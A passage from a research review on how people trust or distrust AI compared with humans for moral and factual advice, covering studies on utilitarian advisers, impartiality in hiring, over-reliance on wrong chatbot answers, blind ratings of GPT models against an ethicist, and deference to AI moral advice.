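In the last two studies, people saw unlabeled advisers judge three versions of one dilemma and guessed which adviser was the AI. The third study, with 189 people, used the crying baby dilemma. The second version changed an irrelevant detail (smothering with a pillow instead of a hand), and the third version raised the number of people saved from five to 100. One adviser always opposed the killing, another changed position only for the larger number, and another changed only for the pillow. Participants thought the one swayed by the pillow was most likely to be an AI, which suggests that they expected machines to be erratic.

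But none of these advisers was a consistent utilitarian. The fourth study, of 377 people, added one and used a new dilemma, in which a gunman will spare the others in an office if an employee kills a colleague. This time, 48.5 per cent of participants picked the consistent utilitarian as the adviser most likely to be an AI. Participants put the most trust in the adviser who always opposed killing, and most often picked that adviser as human.

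People trusted an adviser who never changed position more than one who changed when the number of people saved rose from five to 1,000, even though they agreed with both about as much. This is hard to square with the idea that people value flexibility, since the adviser who changed was responding to the circumstances. People may want whoever decides their pay to have room for mercy, but prefer firm principles in someone who advises on killing.

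### The impartiality puzzle

If a decision-maker can't make exceptions, it can't favour friends. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager would decide and one where an AI would. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial). Yet about 77 per cent chose the manager.

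This makes sense if people want impartiality for everyone else but not for themselves. The same participants thought they had a better chance of getting the job from the human, and one wrote, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm."

In the next study, 369 people chose between a human and an AI to make decisions about hiring, lay-offs, loans and university admission. The human openly favoured certain demographic groups, while the AI was idealised, described as judging applicants on their qualifications alone. When the bias favoured the participants, 63 per cent chose the human, compared with 19 per cent when it was against them and 37 per cent when they did not know its direction. People seem to value impartiality largely as protection against unfavourable bias.

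A subtler cue had less effect. In a third study, 318 people imagined being a shop manager whose profession either respected them or looked down on them. Among the respected managers, 19 per cent wanted an AI to interview them, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Most people in both groups still chose a human, so the preference reversed only when Claudy and colleagues stated the bias explicitly.

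People's views on whether AI or humans make fairer decisions also vary. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) cites a survey in which 54 per cent of respondents thought an AI would make fairer decisions and 33 per cent thought a human would. It also cites several studies that found the opposite, including some on criminal justice.

Impartiality matters more when someone else has already settled the moral question. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of companies that used either an AI or a human executive to enforce existing ethical standards. In a study about a bank, people rated the company and its enforcer 5.24 out of 7 when the enforcer was an AI and 4.21 when it was an executive. They were less suspicious of the AI's motives. But they had read that the bank paid its executives according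 to profits, which gave the human an obvious reason to cheat.

Another of the five studies asked 302 Americans whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 47, or roughly even, when the job was to enforce existing labour standards, and 34 when it was to decide what the standards should be. About half of the group asked about setting standards explained their answer by saying that moral decisions need a human, compared with a third of the group asked about enforcement.

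### Distrust of the judgement or of its source

If people distrust machines because they object to maximisation or utilitarian reasoning, they are objecting to the content of a judgement and should also distrust humans who reason the same way. Dietvorst and Bartels found this distrust towards employees trained to maximise, and Myers and Everett found it towards human advisers who recommended killing one person to save several. The distrust should also disappear when a machine gives rule-based advice, but people still distrust the machine.

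Some of the distrust must therefore come from the source alone. If people think a machine's good moral advice is a fluke, they have a reason to discount it even when they agree with it. Bigman and Gray's idea that machines lack the mind for moral judgement also predicts distrust of the source. The hope of charming a human concerns the source too, but it can only affect people who have something to gain, so it can't explain why Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines deciding about strangers.

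The wish for discretion fits neither description neatly. People who want discretion object to any decision-maker who can't depart from a rule, and in the slider experiments the rule-bound human was no more popular than the algorithm. This wish would also give people little reason to resist advice, which they can ignore, but Myers and Everett's participants still distrusted AI advisers.

A direct test would show people utilitarian and rule-based judgements from humans and machines, some with source labels and some without. Any distrust that remained without the labels would be of the content, not the source.

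These objections need different remedies. A developer can answer an objection to the content of a machine's moral judgements by changing how the system weighs people's interests, or by stating which moral rules it will not break. Neither step helps if people think the machine's good answers are luck, though a long record of sound judgements might. Hiding the fact that advice came from a machine would remove the distrust without improving the advice, so it would be a poor remedy if the distrust is justified. People who want discretion need someone who has real authority to depart from the rule and can do so without suffering personally for it.

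The two kinds of distrust should also lead reviewers to make different mistakes. Someone who distrusts AI as a source will be too ready to override its moral recommendations, including sound ones. Someone who distrusts utilitarian content will mainly override recommendations that sacrifice one person's interests to benefit others, whether they come from an AI or a human colleague.

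## Do people trust machines too much on matters of fact?

The claim that people trust machines too much on matters of fact combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that people prefer a machine's answer to a human's on factual questions. The other is that they trust machines more than the machines' accuracy warrants. A driver who listens to a navigation app instead of a passenger prefers the machine, which is sensible if the app is usually right. Only the app's errors can show whether the driver trusts it too much, because people who follow correct advice end up right whether or not they checked it.

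### Which tasks people prefer to leave to machines

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on preference, pooling 442 results from 163 studies that compared people's responses to AI and to humans, with 82,078 participants in total. Qin and colleagues propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27), and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

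A d of 0.27 is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, it means a participant rating an AI gives a higher rating than one rating a human about 58 times in 100. In the other contexts, this happens about 36 times in 100.

Coders, not the original participants, judged how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personal treatment the task needed. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports, for example, that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. AI has also proved at least as good as people at diagnosing skin cancer, but people are reluctant to rely on it for this because they want a diagnosis to take account of them personally. Whether a mole is cancerous is as much a matter of fact as when a picture was painted, so people's preferences do not closely follow the distinction between factual and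 moral questions.

A supplementary analysis gave a similar result. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning each of the 93 contexts involved. Qin and colleagues found a slight preference for humans (d = −0.20) in tasks that required a lot of reasoning and little personal treatment. People apparently favour a machine for an analytical task only if they believe that the machine is better at it.

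Even in the contexts most favourable to AI, the results vary widely. After removing eight outliers, Qin and colleagues estimated that four out of five new studies in such contexts would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes mild aversion. They pooled only articles from 2022 or earlier, so the analysis provides little evidence about people who use chatbots every day.

The preference for AI was also stronger in studies of attitudes, such as ratings of trust, than in studies of behaviour, such as changing a forecast after advice. Surveys may therefore exaggerate how much more people rely on machines than on other people. But this compares different studies, and the studies of behaviour may also have used different tasks.

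The description of a task can also change the preference. In an experiment reported in *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) advertised dating and financial advice online. For dating advice, which seemed more subjective, about 2.1 per cent of people clicked when the advice came from a human and 0.5 per cent when it came from an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8 and 1.6 per cent, too close to tell apart, so people did not favour the algorithm even on the subject that seemed more objective. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) summarises a further test, in which the algorithmic dating service attracted more clicks when its advertisement added that studies show objective data is the best way to choose a partner.

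Castelo and colleagues also had people use an algorithm to predict the future value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, although both groups answered the same question. The difference disappeared among people who had first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. If a few sentences can make a forecast seem like a matter of feeling, others might make a moral question seem technical.

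### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

In an Italian experiment reported in *Social influences in the digital era*, Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022) showed 156 people pictures of 138 to 288 white dots for seven seconds, too briefly to count them. After making a first estimate, participants saw each picture again, followed by two estimates, one supposedly from a human and one from an AI. One was always 15 per cent too high and the other 15 per cent too low. The AI's estimate was the high one for half of the participants.

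People leaned towards the AI, with new estimates that differed on average from the AI's by 26 per cent and from the human's by 31 per cent. The effect was small (d = 0.20), but 121 of the 156 participants said that the AI was more accurate. The two sources were actually equally accurate, and giving them equal weight would have produced the correct number. Participants could not have known this, so their lean towards the AI is better explained by a belief that machines are good at counting than by a failure to check.

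Riva and colleagues then gave 102 other people a task with no correct answer. Participants saw pictures from a card game, each with two words that might describe it, one supposedly suggested by a human and the other by an AI. They marked a point between the two words on an 11-point scale. On average, their answer was about a quarter of a point from the middle of the scale, toward the human's word.

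This apparent contrast, with the machine ahead on facts and the human ahead on interpretation, rests on two small effects in different groups of people, and a more direct test did not find the same pattern. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, gave 354 adults in South Korea both kinds of task. The participants counted shapes and estimated the length of a person's arm, and they also judged someone's personality from an image and the theme of an artwork. After giving a first answer, each participant saw four opinions. Half saw them under ordinary Korean names and half under the names and logos of well-known AI services, with the same numbers in both cases.

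People moved further towards opinions that came from AI, and they moved further on objective tasks than on subjective ones, whatever the source. But AI's advantage over humans did not differ significantly between objective and subjective tasks. When Lee and colleagues analysed each type of task separately, only the counting tasks showed a clear preference for AI. Their experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. Still, it does not support the idea that people switch to human advisers whenever a question has no factual answer.

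### When the answer is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), tests over-reliance more directly. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer, and some could also get an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that the model would make something up. The team in the film wears red and white, but the model's answers included blue and bright yellow.

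In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36 and 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 and 3 per cent. The other three experiments also varied whether participants earned money for accuracy. In half of the groups, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the percentage of questions declined and the percentage answered correctly.

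| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Advice on request | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Advice on request, with reminders of any payment | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Advice on request, with reminders of any payment | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
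| Advice shown automatically | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Without payment, people with the AI were right 9.2 per cent of the time across the three experiments, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. Some people with the AI therefore gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right on their own.

Their scores are close to the 6 to 11 per cent or so that they would have got by copying every suggestion from the model. Almost all of the model's recorded answers were wrong, but the marking scheme accepted "green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle and arguably accepted another answer about a white football kit.

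People with the AI were also far more confident. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, it averaged 29.6 among people who had no AI and 75.9 among those who did. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. When they had to request the AI's advice, paid participants did so on about 0.5 fewer questions out of six on average, or about 0.75 fewer if they were also reminded of the payment. Among participants with access to the AI, those who were paid gave more correct answers in all three experiments. They also declined to answer more often in the two experiments with reminders, though still much less often than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of this.

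The remaining over-reliance cost participants money. Under the payment rule, they could decline a question at no cost, so answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In the last experiment, the averages imply that people who saw AI advice lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without it.

### What a test with wrong answers can show

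Participants may have been sensible to trust the AI even though it was usually wrong, because they presumably did not know that anyone had chosen the questions to make it fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has good reason to believe it about a football kit, and even to feel confident. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue from the AI's errors that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. Better evidence that people trusted the AI too much is that they gave wrong answers to questions they could have got right by themselves.

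The choice of questions also limits how far the results generalise. If an AI answers 90 out of 100 film questions correctly, a user who copies every answer will get 90 right, far more than most people would manage alone. The experiments show what happens on the other ten, but not how common such questions are. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the six questions on newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all failed on the hardest one but were often right about the others. It is also untested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. A reviewer of a good system sees mostly correct outputs, which could make an occasional wrong one harder to notice.

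Questions about obscure film details are also an extreme case because most people don't already have an answer in mind. According to *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, machines influence people's judgements most reliably when a task is hard or time is short. A specialist who has already reached a firm conclusion may be much harder to sway.

The experiments also compared people who had an AI with people who had no adviser, human or machine, so they can't show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a person. A friend who confidently gave the wrong colour might have misled them just as much. The same problem applies to experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. As Marcoccia and colleagues describe them, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident.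 They clearly relied on wrong answers, but the experiments don't show how much of that reliance came from the adviser being a machine.

Wrong advice can also affect people's judgement after the advice stops. Riva and colleagues had participants estimate the dots again without advice. Those who had seen an AI guess too high now gave estimates about 35 dots above their first ones, compared with 16 for those who had seen it guess too low. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the help stopped. Giving reviewers some cases without the AI may therefore not restore the judgement they had before using it.

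### A factual error in a decision to kill

People can also rely on a machine's factual claim while making a moral decision. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone warfare with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. They reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, and a symbol on each picture marked it as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

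The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and in fact it agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent of the time online. In those rounds, where random guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

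When participants changed their identification, they usually changed their decision about whether to fire as well. When the robot disagreed, they went against what their first identification had implied in 62 per cent of the laboratory decisions and 67 per cent of the online ones. Bigman and Gray's participants strongly objected to a machine deciding on a drone strike. In this study people made the decision themselves, but a random answer to a factual question often determined it. The moral stakes had some effect, since participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

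Their trust seems to have come from a belief that the robot was competent. Online participants rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and those who thought it more intelligent deferred to it more often. A humanlike body made almost no difference. People reversed their identification in 68 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer as text. When the robot happened to agree with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information.

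Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. This was harder than it sounds, because someone who is right 65 per cent of the time would expect even a perfect robot to disagree in about four rounds out of 12. This robot disagreed in about six, and participants never learned who had been right. They also knew that their own memory was unreliable, and those who gave way had been less confident to begin with than those who stood firm. Giving way is reasonable for a person who believes that the robot is better at the task, so the participants' mistake was to believe this without evidence.

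Real targeting does not work like this memory game, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge, and their participants were not soldiers. The experiments show how easily a wrong identification can lead to a lethal decision, but they did not include a human adviser, and a confident one might have had the same effect as the machine.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measures how much the same people rely on a machine's factual advice and on its moral advice. The claim that people distrust machines about morals but trust them too much about facts depends on that comparison. Without it, the claim rests on comparing separate groups of studies, which differ in more than topic.

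Most of the moral studies ask people whether a machine should decide, while most of the factual ones record what people do with its advice. People might well object to a machine having the final say on a factual question such as a cancer diagnosis, and they might follow its advice on a moral one. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, for example, avatars supposedly controlled by AI influenced people's judgements of moral character about as much as those supposedly controlled by humans. At least part of the contrast could therefore come from the difference between asking for opinions and observing behaviour.

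The closest evidence to a comparison within the same people comes from military cadets who worked with a robot adviser for three months. One told Tossell and colleagues that it was "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Another thought that it probably had decent information behind its suggestion but did not fully trust its moral reasoning. These cadets drew the distinction that the claim describes, but they were only reporting what they trusted. The researchers did not test whether they accepted false intelligence from the robot.

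Kramer and colleagues asked the same people about many moral and non-moral decisions, but they asked who should decide and gave no advice. Lee and colleagues came closer to the test needed here by measuring how much advice changed the same people's answers to objective and subjective questions. Their design would need some plainly wrong advice, and moral questions as difficult as the factual ones, because people take more advice when they are unsure. Researchers could then check whether a cadet who rejects a robot's moral advice will also accept its false report about where the enemy is.

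## How is machine moral reasoning rated when its source is hidden?

Blind ratings can help separate distrust of a machine's moral judgements from distrust of the machine itself, because readers who see a text without a source label can respond only to its content and writing. If other readers rate the same text lower when it carries an AI label, the text can't explain the lower rating.

### GPT-4 against philosophy students

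Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran an early blind comparison of this kind in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. In an ordinary Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's, so a machine can fail by giving noticeably better answers. Aharoni and colleagues therefore borrowed a comparative moral test proposed in 2000, in which the judge says whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if the judge rates its answers at least as moral as the person's.

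Researchers asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five were moral violations, such as a robbery at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the students' best explanation of each act with the first one that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced. For each pair, US adults chose which author seemed to have more of traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness, or indicated no preference. The abstract gives the sample as 299 adults, but the analysis covers 286.

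If a participant chose GPT-4 six times and the student three times, GPT-4 led by three. On average, GPT-4 led by 3.0 for intelligence, 2.1 for agreement and 1.5 for trustworthiness. It also led on virtue, fairness, rationality and being a better person, but not significantly on compassion, emotion or bias. Its overall lead was larger for the moral violations than for the breaches of convention. Yet when the researchers later asked the same people how willing they would be to ask an AI for moral advice, the average answer was 2.38 out of 5.

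The blinding worked unusually well. Before the researchers mentioned AI, only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the passages. Once participants knew that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, between 58 and 82 per cent correctly identified it, depending on the pair. The passages were visibly different, but hardly anyone had attributed the differences to a machine before being told.

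Those differences may also explain the ratings. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style. The original study does not rule this out. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief. When asked how the passages differed, 70 per cent of participants mentioned word choice and 70 per cent mentioned length. In the example that Aharoni and colleagues print, both passages condemn the robbery. The student objects that the man robbed "a hard-working person", while GPT-4 refers to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A reader could find GPT-4 more intelligent because its language is more academic, without thinking its moral judgement is any better.

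### AI against a professional ethicist

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. This is a harder test of moral expertise than a comparison with first-year philosophy students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but not significantly more nuanced. In an earlier study for the same paper, 501 Americans preferred explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to those of ordinary people, by margins that The Decoder describes as small.

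GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns and Appiah's answers. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than he did, which could explain part of its lead.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to avoid both problems. They chose 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4 came out, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that the styles would match. Their 187 participants were 100 people recruited online, 69 Wharton business students and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). One of the experts gave no ratings.

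Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true difference is probably between 0.26 points in Appiah's favour and 0.48 points in the AI's, so these ratings are compatible with a modest lead for the AI like the one Dillion and colleagues reported.

Other raters saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one. They chose the AI's answer 57 per cent of the time. The rate was 59.6 per cent among people recruited online, 55.5 per cent among the experts and 51.3 per cent among the business students. Only the online group's rate differs clearly from an even split. Only 11 experts made these choices, so the true rate among similar experts could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

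In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to assuming that crowd workers making casual evaluations are more reliable than Appiah, who may have thought about a dilemma for a long time. A hurried reader may reject a sound answer because it is difficult. The expert panel helps address this objection because its members were better placed to appreciate such an answer. They showed no clear preference for Appiah's answers, but the panel was too small to settle the question.

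### High ratings and sound judgement

Even a large expert panel would judge how good the advice seemed. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can convince people that its ethical advice is good. Matching GPT-4's style to Appiah's reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since Appiah's style is presumably persuasive too.

Tests that compare a model's verdicts with people's have a similar weakness. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of LLMs and found that they focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. A model can match those judgements without having stable reasons for its own. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers could shift when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Someone who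 reads one well-written answer cannot notice this inconsistency, because it appears only when the question is asked again.

High ratings for one model may not carry over to another either. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with newer models, and moral advice can change sharply between models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes asking GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o1-mini, 1,000 times each about the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley 41.5 per cent of the time and o1-mini 99.2 per cent. GPT-4o never recommended pushing a man off the footbridge, but o1-mini recommended it 40.1 per cent of the time. Myers and Everett found that people distrust such advice, so raters who liked GPT-4o's answers might well dislike o1-mini's, even with the source hidden.

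### What the label changes

For their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues recruited another 642 people online and showed each person five of the 20 dilemmas. One group saw no advice and said whether, in the letter-writer's place, they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4 per cent of the dilemmas. A second group read Appiah's and GPT-4's advice with truthful labels and judged GPT-4's more useful 46.8 per cent of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and preferred GPT-4's 53.7 per cent of the time.

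Meincke and colleagues had predicted the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent because they expected people to become more accepting once they saw how good the advice was. But the first group chose an adviser, while the second compared two texts, and the researchers acknowledge that this difference could account for some of the rise. The first group also had to imagine what ChatGPT would write, and probably did not expect it to imitate Appiah.

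For four of the dilemmas, including one about moving other people's unattended belongings on a beach, participants favoured the AI less after reading its advice. In these cases, Appiah gave clear instructions, while the AI's advice was more abstract.

The second and third groups differed only in whether they saw the labels. The labels reduced the AI's share by about seven percentage points, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense because the advice was identical. This effect is much smaller than the first group's answers would suggest, since those answers alone could be read as showing that people reject AI moral advice by almost three to one.

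The label may also have helped Appiah more than it hurt the AI. Participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice out of 7. Based on calculations from the published regression, the AI's average was 5.05 without labels and 4.90 with them, a drop that was not statistically significant. Appiah's average was 4.94 without labels and 5.18 with them. The label identified Appiah as the newspaper's expert, so some of the increase could reflect respect for his credentials.

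Two studies outside ethics also suggest that a human label raises ratings. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how source labels affect judgements of faulty arguments. Average trust in the commenter was 2.93 with an AI label, 2.83 with no label, and significantly higher than both with a human label. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated the overall quality of AI-written advice higher when a label attributed it to another source than when it had no label (d = 0.42).

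A bonus for humans would lead to different mistakes than a penalty for machines. A reviewer who gives extra credit to humans may treat the AI fairly but still approve a colleague's bad moral judgement too easily. Checking how often that reviewer overrides the AI would not reveal the problem.

### When readers guess the source

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied how readers' guesses about whether a machine wrote a text relate to their agreement with it. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 (davinci-002 and davinci-003), asking for a yes-or-no verdict and a written justification each time. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a trolley, or personal ones, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge.

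Another 153 people then read about 45 responses each, roughly half written by AI and the rest by humans. For each response, they guessed the source and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned five cents for every correct guess. Accuracy was 64 per cent among those who saw davinci-002's responses and 71 per cent among those who saw davinci-003's.

Garcia and colleagues compared agreement with human and AI responses, both by who actually wrote them and by who participants thought wrote them. The table combines the results for both models.

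| Scenario | Sorted by true source | Sorted by believed source |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | More agreement with humans (d = 0.58) | More agreement with humans (d = 0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemma | No significant difference (d = 0.19) | More agreement with humans (d = 0.31) |
| Personal dilemma | More agreement with AI (d = 0.49) | More agreement with humans (d = 0.50) |

Sorting ratings by true source can't show bias, because human and AI responses differ in quality and often in their verdicts. Davinci-003 endorsed the sacrifice in personal dilemmas less often than people did, so participants may have agreed with it more because they also opposed the sacrifice, not because they admired its reasoning. Sorting ratings by believed source gives cleaner evidence. If people agree less with responses they believe are AI-written, even when AI responses are no worse on average, poor AI writing can't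 explain the lower agreement.

The non-moral row does not meet that condition because participants agreed less with the real AI responses, so even an unprejudiced participant who guessed every source correctly would have shown a gap. The dilemmas are more informative because participants did not agree less with the real AI responses to them. But the penalty was no larger for dilemmas than for everyday choices, so it gives no sign that participants especially distrusted machines on moral questions.

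Garcia and colleagues conclude that people prefer AI's answers to the hardest dilemmas while denying that an AI wrote them. Their data support this less well than the table suggests, because the two findings in its last row come mainly from different groups of participants. The preference for AI responses was significant only among those who read davinci-003's responses. The penalty for responses believed to be AI-written was large among those who read davinci-002's (d = 0.84) but undetectable among those who read davinci-003's (d = 0.11).

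To test the role of style, Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's justifications to be short, plain and occasionally misspelled. A further 77 people found these harder to identify, though they still did better than chance. In personal dilemmas, they showed no preference between responses actually written by humans and by AI, but they still agreed less with those they believed were AI-written (d = 0.40). The lack of preference is weak evidence that polished writing explained AI's advantage, because davinci-002 had no significant advantage before the rewriting, and cutting each justification to a sentence or two probably removed some of its reasoning too.

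### Which came first, the guess or the disagreement?

Participants formed these beliefs about authorship while reading the text they agreed or disagreed with, rather than being assigned them, so the disagreement may have come before the belief. Someone who thinks machines have poor moral judgement might read an appalling answer and conclude that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people are uncomfortable agreeing with an AI and resolve the discomfort by attributing the text to a human.

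Certain words could also have led participants both to disagree with a response and to guess that a machine wrote it. A statistical model trained on the responses linked words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" with disagreement, and "murder" with agreement. In the rewritten set, participants also took the language of costs and benefits as a sign of AI. This fits Myers and Everett's finding that people expect machines to be utilitarian, although neither version of GPT-3.5 was more utilitarian than the human respondents. A reader could therefore reject "it would save five lives" as a reason for killing and also guess that a machine wrote it, without the guess causing the rejection. Even the link with disagreement is uncertain, because these words appear most often in the personal dilemmas, where both people and models were least willing to endorse the proposed act.

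The direction of causation matters for oversight because reviewers usually know which recommendations come from an AI. If belief in AI authorship causes disagreement, that knowledge will lead them to reject some sound recommendations. If disagreement causes the belief, the study shows a prejudice about what machines are like, but gives no reason to expect worse decisions from reviewers who already know the source.

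Randomly assigning labels can separate these explanations, because a reader's opinion of a text can't affect which label it carries. Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned people to see labels or not, and the AI did about seven percentage points worse when people saw them. This supports the view that knowing the source changes some judgements. The seven-point drop is also a better guide to the size of the effect than the gaps Garcia and colleagues found, which may include disagreement that came before readers guessed the source.

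## Do people follow machine moral advice that they say they distrust?

If people follow an AI's moral advice even when they rate the AI poorly, their distrust gives them little protection against bad advice.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three studies of people in the United Kingdom to test whether distrust of AI moral advice reduces its influence. They used everyday dilemmas rather than ones about sacrificing a life, which few people will ever face. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online.

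### Less trusted but still persuasive

In the first study, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Some participants always got advice favouring the altruistic choice, such as keeping the promise to the uncle, while others always got advice favouring the selfish one. Some read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. All participants then marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish choice) to 50 (the altruistic one).

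People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than people who read altruistic advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference to this gap. Yet participants rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and they trusted him more when the advice was altruistic. Myers and Everett also found that people trust AI advisers less than human ones even when the advice is identical. The ChatGPT label lowered people's opinion of the adviser, but they rated the quality of the advice about the same under either label. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports a similar pattern for advice on societal and personal problems.

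The study by Landes and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that the two advisers were equally persuasive. Its results are consistent with a difference of roughly ten points in either direction, which is nearly as large as the effect of the advice. The study also had little distrust to test, since the two advisers' reliability ratings were less than seven points apart.

The second study created far more distrust. After giving a first answer to a dilemma, 490 people helped test an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. They asked it two questions of their own and read its advice on another dilemma. The researchers instructed it to be useful to some participants and useless to others. When one person asked what to do about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted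 plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful version's advice 38.0 and the useless version's −33.4.

Everyone then returned to the first dilemma and read one of the passages from the first study, this time presented as AdviceAI's advice. Among people who had used the useful version, answers differed by about 24 points depending on whether the advice was selfish or altruistic. The gap was slightly, but not significantly, wider among those who had used the useless version. Allowing for chance, the useless version's bad record could have reduced the advice's influence by about five points at most, so this result is much firmer than the first study's. Participants said they would be more willing to follow the useful version's advice, even though the two versions had just influenced answers to about the same extent.

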